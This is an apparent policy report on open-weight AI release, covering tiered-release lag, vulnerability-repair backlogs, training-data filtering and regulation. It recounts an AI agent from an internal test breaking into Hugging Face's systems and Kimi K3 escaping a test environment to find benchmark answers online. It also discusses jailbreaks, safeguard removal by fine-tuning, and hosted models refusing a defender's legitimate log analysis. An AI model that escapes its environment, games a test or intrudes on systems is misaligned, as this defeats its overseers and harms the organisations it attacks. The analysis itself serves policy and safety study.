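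The new ability didn't generalize far. Wei and colleagues held some viruses out of the training data to test the model on them. On close relatives of the viruses it had trained on, the model soon predicted sequences as well as it did harmless ones. On more distant relatives, its prediction error fell by about 20% in one experiment and hardly at all in another. An attacker would therefore need data fairly close to the virus of interest, though much of that data is public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) similarly found that leaving out dangerous data worked for protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect.

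Fine-tuning a biological model used to take experience in computational biology, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement. Tiered release of language models does little to prevent this, because the biological models are usually open already. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The survey found no link between how open a tool was and how useful it would be for misuse.

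Further training has improved hacking more than any other hazardous capability. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss achieved little, but Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score by training the same base model further. The results probably differed because the models started at different skill levels. Reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce if a model always fails, and gpt-oss never got through a simulated network without hints. By 2026, open models succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them.

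Z.ai had far more money and staff than the attacker OpenAI had imagined, and it is unclear whether a seven-figure budget would have been enough. But anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June onward, and a well-funded group could have secretly tried the same further training. GLM-5.2 looked well below the threshold that Anthropic had in effect set with Claude Mythos Preview, but further training brought its successor close to that threshold. A developer that wants the fifth premise to hold for hacking therefore has to publish models far enough below the threshold to allow for such a gain.

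## What a delay of some months is worth

Few open developers leave such a wide margin below the threshold, so the safety case for tiered release depends mostly on delay. A delay is valuable because it postpones harm and gives defenders time to build lasting protection. Six months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but in 2026 defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Most defences against biological attack take longer than six months to build, so in biology a delay does little more than postpone the harm.

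### From threshold to open release

If the best closed model crosses a hazard threshold at time T and the best open model lags it by L, the open model crosses the threshold at T + L. For exploit development, T was April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and L was a little under five months.

Open models will eventually cross the threshold unless their developers stop releasing better ones or the lag at that threshold grows without limit. They can cross it even if the lag lengthens from one threshold to the next. Suppose closed and open models both start at 100 points, and closed models gain 20 points a year while open ones gain 10. Closed models reach 140 points after two years and open models after four. They reach 180 after four and eight years, respectively. The lag doubles from two years to four, but open models still cross both thresholds.

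A finite delay can still be valuable. Suppose a capability causes $1 billion of damage a month once open models have it (the figures here are invented). A five-month delay saves $5 billion even if nobody prepares. If defenders use those months to halve the later damage, they save another $500 million every month, and after ten months this second saving exceeds the first.

### Who the delay holds back

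Withholding a model delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunists with few resources, and defenders spread across many organisations. When a developer withholds a model, the adversaries and defenders look for an adequate substitute. They might distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. The adversaries might also steal the weights.

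In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. Adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year and so take 1.05 years on average (1 ÷ 0.95). Defenders find one at a rate of 0.70 a year and take 1.43 years on average. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

We can then compare how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. If a group finds a substitute after T years and keeps it, its discounted time with the capability is e^(−rT) ÷ r, where r is the discount rate. Averaging over all possible values of T, for a group that finds substitutes at rate s, gives

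*s ÷ (r × (s + r))*

At a discount rate of 0.1, adversaries get 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 1.05), or 9.05 discounted years, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.1 × 0.80), or 8.75. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.3 discounted years. Immediate release would give both groups 10, so defenders lose 1.25 discounted years from withholding and adversaries lose 0.95. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the advantage falls to about 0.18 discounted years.

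This result seems to favour release, but it leaves out the opportunists, who have almost no way to find a substitute. The table uses the same rates to show what each group would have after one year.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Chance of access that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

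Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage each group would do or prevent with the AI model, and on how much is lost by being unable to recall it. The analytical model takes these values as inputs.

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it about 1.7 years later. The exact length means little, because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a period of early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release without safeguards in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. The best policy also depended on the amount of misuse by opportunists.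 Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases when that misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest quarter.

Some assumptions in Commey's model fit the AI market badly. It assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but one strong open release supplies both at once. If both groups are mostly waiting for the next model from Z.ai or Moonshot, the adversaries' advantage could be smaller than 0.3 years. Commey's model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. Its basic version assumes that everyone can use open weights as soon as they appear, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, and few small defenders have that many.

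Which side finds substitutes faster is an assumption. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. Over one year, release then adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

### Protecting systems before the window closes

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries get the same capability. Suppose defenders finish this work at rate m, adversaries find a substitute at rate s, and the model becomes public after t years. The rate at which defenders finish at a given moment u is m × e^(−mu), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−su). Multiplying these and integrating from 0 to t gives the chance that defenders finish first:

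*m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))*

The first factor is the defenders' chance of beating the adversaries if the model never becomes public. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

If m is 2, defenders take six months on average. With an adversary rate of 0.95 and a six-month window, the two factors are 0.68 and 0.77, so defenders have about a 52% chance of finishing in time. An unlimited window would raise this only to 68%, because adversaries can find a substitute without waiting for publication.

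Under tiered release, the window closes when any developer publishes an equally capable model. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, and described it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. At the same rates, four months gives defenders a 42% chance and seven months gives them 56%. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access, which gives about 7%. Two weeks may be enough to test a model but is rarely enough to repair the software it can attack.

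### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use such a window. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the project began on 7 April 2026 and that about 50 initial partners received Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software and reported flaws to the people who maintain each project.

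*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a November count by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. By this count, seven months after the project began, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

Anthropic's own total is higher, at 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%, on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, while the ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed".

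The apparent rate of repair depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that repairs had almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But Anthropic's total of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from the September figure of 421 reported by Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. Anthropic's total is probably the better measure of repairs, because a published fix can protect users whether or not anyone has updated the ledger.

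Even by Anthropic's figures, repairs fell far behind discovery. Its totals for 22 May, quoted on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the later reports were still recent, and some were mistaken, so this backlog overstates how many real flaws maintainers had neglected.

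These figures also give a rough check on the deployment rate. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. At a rate of 2 a year, they would have patched 59%. A rate of 1.1 fits better, and it lowers the defenders' chance of finishing within half a year from 52% to 34%. The true rate could be a little higher, because some reports needed no patch, or lower, because a patch protects only the people who install it.

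The bottleneck is the number of people available to check the flaws that models find. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it lacked the people to validate the rest. Its new scanner lets projects receive findings directly, which moves the work of checking them to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine.

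AI may eventually speed up repairs as much as it has sped up discovery, but current models often write poor patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. The flaws were complex, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

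The open-source figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved, because they omit the flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. A company with its own security staff and control over its updates can make much better use of a short delay than a volunteer can.

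VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered and knew of attacks on only two. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that private reporting worked, or that criminals still had easier ways in. If criminals don't yet need new flaws, the early months of a delay prevent less damage than the test scores suggest, but defenders can still use that time to prepare.

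Governments could make the next window more useful by paying for the work that comes after flaws are found. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found by AI, ranks them and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

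The strongest case against closed models comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands.

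The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports two responses. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders need open models because they can use them "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

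The incident shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, did not name the providers that refused or run a matched comparison. Better access could also have solved the problem without public weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has already checked, or a private copy of a model running inside the defender's own systems. A company would have to arrange either one before an attack.

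OpenAI later said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during internal tests with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, OpenAI's August investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models went rogue, because people chose to reduce the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Keeping the weights closed gave Hugging Face no time to prepare, because it faced the capability before the public could use the model.

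### Patches and vaccines

A delay of several months is more useful against hacking than against biological threats because software is quick to change and easy to copy. A developer writes a patch once and can send it to millions of computers. A vaccine requires researchers to run trials, factories to make every dose and health workers to give it to people. The first Covid-19 vaccines won authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer for doses.

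The table applies Commey's formula to defences of different speeds, keeping the adversary rate at 0.95. The deployment times are illustrative.

| Average time to deploy a defence | Two-week window | Six-month window | Two-year window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| Two years | 2% | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Five years | 1% | 8% | 16% | 17% |

A defence that takes five years has only an 8% chance of being ready within a six-month window. If adversaries were slower, with a rate of 0.2 a year instead of 0.95, the chance would rise only to 9%, because the window would still close after six months. For slow defences, a developer would have to start work years before the closed frontier reached the threshold, relying on forecasts instead of the lag.

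The contrast has exceptions. A company that makes synthetic DNA can tighten its own screening within weeks, though a determined buyer may go to a competitor until governments require every supplier to do the same. Some computer systems also change very slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, who points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't safely switch off to update.

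Biological attackers are also slower than hackers because they have to do laboratory work. This gives defenders more time after an open model crosses the threshold, but the laboratory work takes as long whichever models companies publish.

Delaying the open release of a dangerous biological capability can be worthwhile even if the delay is too short to develop vaccines, because the possible harm is so large. Suppose that open access adds a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. A six-month delay then saves 5,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probability within a factor of ten.

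### Small defenders and opportunists

Large companies can often get into a programme such as Glasswing, so closure hurts smaller defenders most. Defenders outside the United States also depend on the American government's decisions. When its order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its models, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection against this.

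*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions drive users towards foreign providers and unsupervised tools, while leaving poorer countries more dependent on companies abroad. The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Much of it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use AI tools their companies have banned, and neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. Poorer countries gain from small open models that run on ordinary servers, but the models nearest the hazard threshold are usually too large for those servers.

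Having a model also doesn't guarantee protection. Woodward and Rogoyski describe poorly funded organisations with old systems that face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defences. Publishing 1.5 terabytes of weights won't make a small clinic without security staff safer. The clinic depends on its software suppliers, and an access programme that reaches them may protect it better than a download would.

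Openness does the clearest harm by equipping people who had no alternative. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2's weak safeguards within about a week of its release. They no longer had to buy malicious models or stolen account keys from other criminals. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

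Closed models aren't completely out of opportunists' reach, since the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sophisticated attackers use hosted models too. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected and disclosed the campaign, but no provider would have seen it if the group had run an open model on its own machines.

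Opportunists still need some skill to use what they download. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many AI-written exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at a much larger scale. He said this before the release of GLM-5.3, which needs less help from its user. As open models do more of an attack by themselves, the number of people who can misuse them will probably grow faster than the number of small organisations that can use them for defence.

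The balance is easier to judge in biology, where keeping a model closed denies useful tools to far fewer defenders than it does in hacking. Defenders of a network may need a model that understands attacks in detail, but a hospital can protect its patients without a model that can help someone build a virus. Vaccine researchers and public laboratories sometimes do need such help, but there are few enough of them for a developer to check each one.

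## Withholding the hazardous skill instead of the strongest model

Few honest users need a model that can help with biological weapons, so a developer could leave that ability out of an open model with little loss to them. Under tiered release, developers withhold models based on general capability, which keeps many harmless abilities from users and may still let a dangerous one through. Withholding based on hazard would avoid both errors if developers can remove the dangerous skill or will hold back a model that has it.

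### Filtering biology out of the training text

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining on an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and doesn't remove this knowledge, so fine-tuning can recover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the dangerous text before pretraining so that fine-tuning would have no dangerous knowledge to recover.

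Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the full text and others on a filtered version. The filter saved compute by first using a list of technical terms to pick out documents that might concern biological threats, then running a classifier on only those. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and no worse on unrelated tests.

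The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance that existing post-training methods provide.

Even so, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and a well-funded team could collect more. Filtering helps mainly because an attacker has to supply the knowledge he wanted from the model. A beginner can't do that, but a skilled team could do it and post the resulting model.

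OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, where halving the biology data made no measurable difference. The two results are compatible because most facts appear in more than one document, so removing half the documents rarely removes every copy of a fact. The table shows the chance that a filter catches every document containing a given fact, if it catches each one independently.

| Documents containing the fact | Filter catches half | Filter catches 99% |
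|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 37% |

A filter can work better than this, because a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, or worse, because a model may infer a missing fact from related text. The larger gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models, and large models remember rarer facts, so it is uncertain how well the result holds for a model the size of Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues say researchers haven't yet established which training content produces which abilities, or how to reliably identify what to filter in very large datasets.

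O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit, since a browser was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's gains in biology. Filtering protects best against requests for knowledge that is hard to find online, and against users who wouldn't know what to search for.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

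The best evidence on filtering training data to limit hacking skills comes from Moonshot. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the data and published scores with and without the cuts.

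akmaier, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter summary of Moonshot's announcement, explains where the ability came from. As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks among those the model practised on. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

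Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
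| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points on K3. The cuts took back 9.5 of those points, or 17%.

That may understate the cuts' effect, because allowing three attempts pushes the scores towards the top of the scale. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the version without the cuts. By this measure, the cuts removed about 28% of the gain over K3. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, so at that pace the cuts set the model back by two to four weeks.

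The cuts did even less to lower the best score among open models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, outscored the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Without the cuts, the best open score would have been 90.5% instead of 85.7%. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered it by 4.8 points, and only until another developer published a better model.

Moonshot produced these figures on its own test, but independent results also show that the released model is very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag between closed and open models has stayed roughly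 the same since July, while open models have become more capable.

Moonshot defends the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro is behind some closed models that have been public for at least three months, which is consistent with the British results. It also argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for publishing a capable model, but it is hard to reconcile with the cuts. Defenders use much the same skill as attackers, so cuts that worked well would also have made the model worse at inspecting old software.

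### Why hacking survives a filter

Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific results found by a few laboratories and recorded in a few papers. A model that hasn't read those papers can't easily make up for it with general intelligence, just as it can't work out by reasoning when a particular village built its church.

Hacking depends less on facts of this kind than on general skills that honest programmers also need. A model that has never seen an exploit can still learn these skills from millions of harmless programs and then combine them.

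Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), including practice on tasks from hundreds of fields. With the security material removed, its exploit score still rose by 47.7 points. Some of that rise could come from security material the filter missed, but most of it probably comes from the general skills.

Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to build exploits then grew beyond what the company had intended. To remove hacking ability properly, a developer would also have to remove much of the model's coding ability. Moonshot and Z.ai earn much of their money from programmers, so neither is likely to do that.

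A missing hacking skill is also easier to restore than missing biological knowledge, because the model can learn it by practising while a computer checks each attempt. Restoring biological knowledge requires the missing text.

The contrast between biology and hacking isn't absolute. Working out why an experiment failed takes reasoning that a model can learn from ordinary science, so a biology filter leaves part of the hazardous skill in place. Some hacking also depends on obscure facts about particular systems, which a filter could remove. But if a developer can filter only one subject thoroughly, biology is the better choice, because filtering it should reduce the danger more and hinder honest users less.

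### How far tamper resistance has got

Filtering has to happen before or during training. A developer that already has a trained model can instead try to make its safeguards resistant to tampering, so that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. If this worked, the fifth premise of the containment argument would be much easier to satisfy.

Attempts to withhold hazardous skills have had poor results so far. Tse and colleagues review "unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and report that they mostly hide it. Researchers have restored the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazard. Refusal training is similarly fragile, and the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

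A defence also has to withstand every way of changing the weights, because an attacker needs only one that works. In a made-up example, a safeguard with a 90% chance of surviving each of eight independent kinds of modification has a 43% chance of surviving all eight. So a defence that does well against one kind of fine-tuning isn't yet a reason to publish a dangerous model.

A 2025 study that Tse and colleagues cite measured the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards, and found that the difference grows with model size. A developer that judges a model by its behaviour with safeguards on is therefore likely to underestimate the dangerous ability of a large model by more than that of a small one.

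One newer method would be well suited to a release boundary based on hazard. During pretraining, the developer steers selected abilities into separate modules, then withholds those modules when it publishes the rest. Paying customers could use the complete model on the developer's servers, while everyone else downloaded a version without the hazardous modules. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, and it will probably have the same trouble with hacking as filtering does, because hacking skill isn't confined to one part of what the model learns. Methods that let weights run only after an authorised decryption step are also untested on frontier models.

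The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but not as a sufficient one. Its research priorities also include worst-case testing before release and preparing society for misuse, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

### Why open models need a lower threshold

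If a developer can't remove a hazardous skill, it can make publication depend on how much of the skill remains. Concordia AI and Z.ai set out a procedure for this in their November 2026 framework. Their central argument is that a closed model can safely be more capable than an open one because its provider can reduce the risk by filtering requests and banning users.

Suppose criminals try to use a closed model for 1,000 serious attacks a year. The provider blocks 80% of these attempts, and the model succeeds in 40% of the rest, so 80 attacks succeed. If society can cope with 100, the model is below the threshold. Once the weights are public, the provider can't block any attempts, and 400 attacks succeed. To stay within the threshold, an open model would have to succeed in at most 10% of attempts, or at most 5% if free access also doubled the number of attempts.

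Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

The procedure requires more than most open developers have done. Evaluators should fine-tune the model for harm and measure what it can then do, and auditors should have full access to the weights. The developer should test again whenever it materially changes the training methods, the data or the tools the model can use. This last rule is sensible because GLM-5.3's exploit score more than doubled without a new base model.

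But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold for open weights should be. It takes its red lines from a companion framework for frontier models in general and leaves the extra margin to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

It also sets a relative standard that could undermine the absolute one, recommending the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and only light measures for models well below it. By this standard, GLM-5.3 might have needed little testing for exploit development, even though it was close to the level that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Developers should therefore use distance from the frontier to judge how much another release adds, but never to decide whether to test for a red line.

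### What the GLM-5.3 delay was for

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would use the two-week delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, as Axios reported.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, and it offered to scan open-source code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, but government testers' later findings were consistent with his warning.

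*GLM-5.3*, an article about the model's weights and licence, reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The delay was useful for testing the model and warning people, but it seems to have been much less useful as a condition of release, because Z.ai set the date before it had the test results. The company could have extended the delay if the tests had gone badly, but it didn't say what result would have made it do so.

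Anthropic's tests in September showed that the strengthened controls also failed. By early September the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, listed 410,074 downloads over the previous month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. Some were probably repeat downloads by automated systems, but even a small fraction of the total would leave far too many copies of the weights to recall.

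The release is hard to reconcile with the framework Z.ai later helped write, since Anthropic had withheld similar ability even in a closed model. Z.ai could reply that it never accepted Anthropic's threshold, or that defenders had used the intervening months well. The second reply is weak for open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November.

### American promises and powers

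Laws could make such conditions compulsory, but a law affects the most capable open models only if it binds the developers most willing to publish them. In late 2026 those were Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies.

In the United States, testing models before release has been largely voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test new systems internally and have outsiders test them before release. Meta was one of them, and it continued to publish the weights of its Llama models, since testing a model doesn't prevent a company from releasing it openly. Such promises can cover open models, but they apply only to the companies that make them.

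CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights but had no power to stop the release. The government has more power over American companies, as its order to Anthropic in June showed. The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the servers.

Washington can pressure Moonshot mainly by restricting its access to chips. The Next Web reports that in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. Stricter controls could slow the development of Moonshot's next model, but they can't stop the company from publishing a model it has already trained.

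In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would apply to companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, but it would not have changed the overall lag in early December, because the best open model was Chinese. An American ban would matter more if Meta caught up or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

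### European duties

The European Union's AI Act is binding, including on foreign developers that make their models available in the EU. It exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of these open models must still evaluate them, test them against adversaries, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections.

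These duties would have required Z.ai to test GLM-5.3, which it did anyway. They don't set a level of hacking skill above which a developer may not publish. European officials can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk or order it to withdraw or recall a model. These powers are strong against a closed model, but once the weights are published, a recall order can remove only the official download page, not the copies.

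Fines are also a weak deterrent for a small company with ambitious investors. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so its maximum fine would have been €15 million. It spent roughly twenty times that maximum on research in the first half of 2026. Collecting the fine from a company with few European assets could take years. A developer could also exclude Europeans in its licence, but the files would still reach them.

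The Act also covers some of what happens after release. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. This could restrain a company that sells a retrained version, but it won't restrain an anonymous user who posts one. Tse and colleagues say that responsibility is still unsettled when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

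### China's draft export controls

China has the most direct authority over the developers that matter most. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites dangers to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week later, while the draft was open for public comment. A week is too short to retrain a model of that size, so Moonshot could hardly have made its cuts in response to the published draft.

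The draft is much weaker as a containment measure because of how it treats open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. For a future model, containment would depend largely on whether officials use the simplified licence to examine hazards or only to register the release.

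It is also unclear whether a general model counts as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 is very good at finding them, but most people use it to write ordinary software. If the final rules cover only specialised tools, they will miss the models that have raised the most concern. But if they cover any model with this skill, they could restrict nearly every strong coding model that a Chinese company wants to publish, which would conflict with Xi Jinping's commitment to openness.

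| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach open weights? | Does it bind the leading Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American voluntary arrangements | No | Only as far as a company has promised | No, unless they join |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with testing and reporting duties | Yes in law, but enforcement is difficult |
| China's draft export controls | Once final | Yes, with an exemption and simpler licensing | Yes |

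China also has softer guidance from TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, which asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues draw on this guidance, but a list of prohibited uses has little effect on someone who intends to commit a crime.

### The sites that host the files

Governments could also regulate the websites where people download models. Tse and colleagues describe these platforms as the natural place for access controls once a developer has given up its own. A platform could check the identity of people who download the most hazardous models, or refuse to host versions with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to take down a Chinese model even though it has no authority over the developer.

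Such an order would have to come before or very soon after publication. Z.ai could also upload its weights to ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba, and users could copy them from one another. Platforms already struggle with modified versions, which are often uploaded without the original model's restrictions. Checks on downloads would probably stop some opportunists, who tend to take whatever is easiest to find, but a criminal group would need only one copy from somewhere else.
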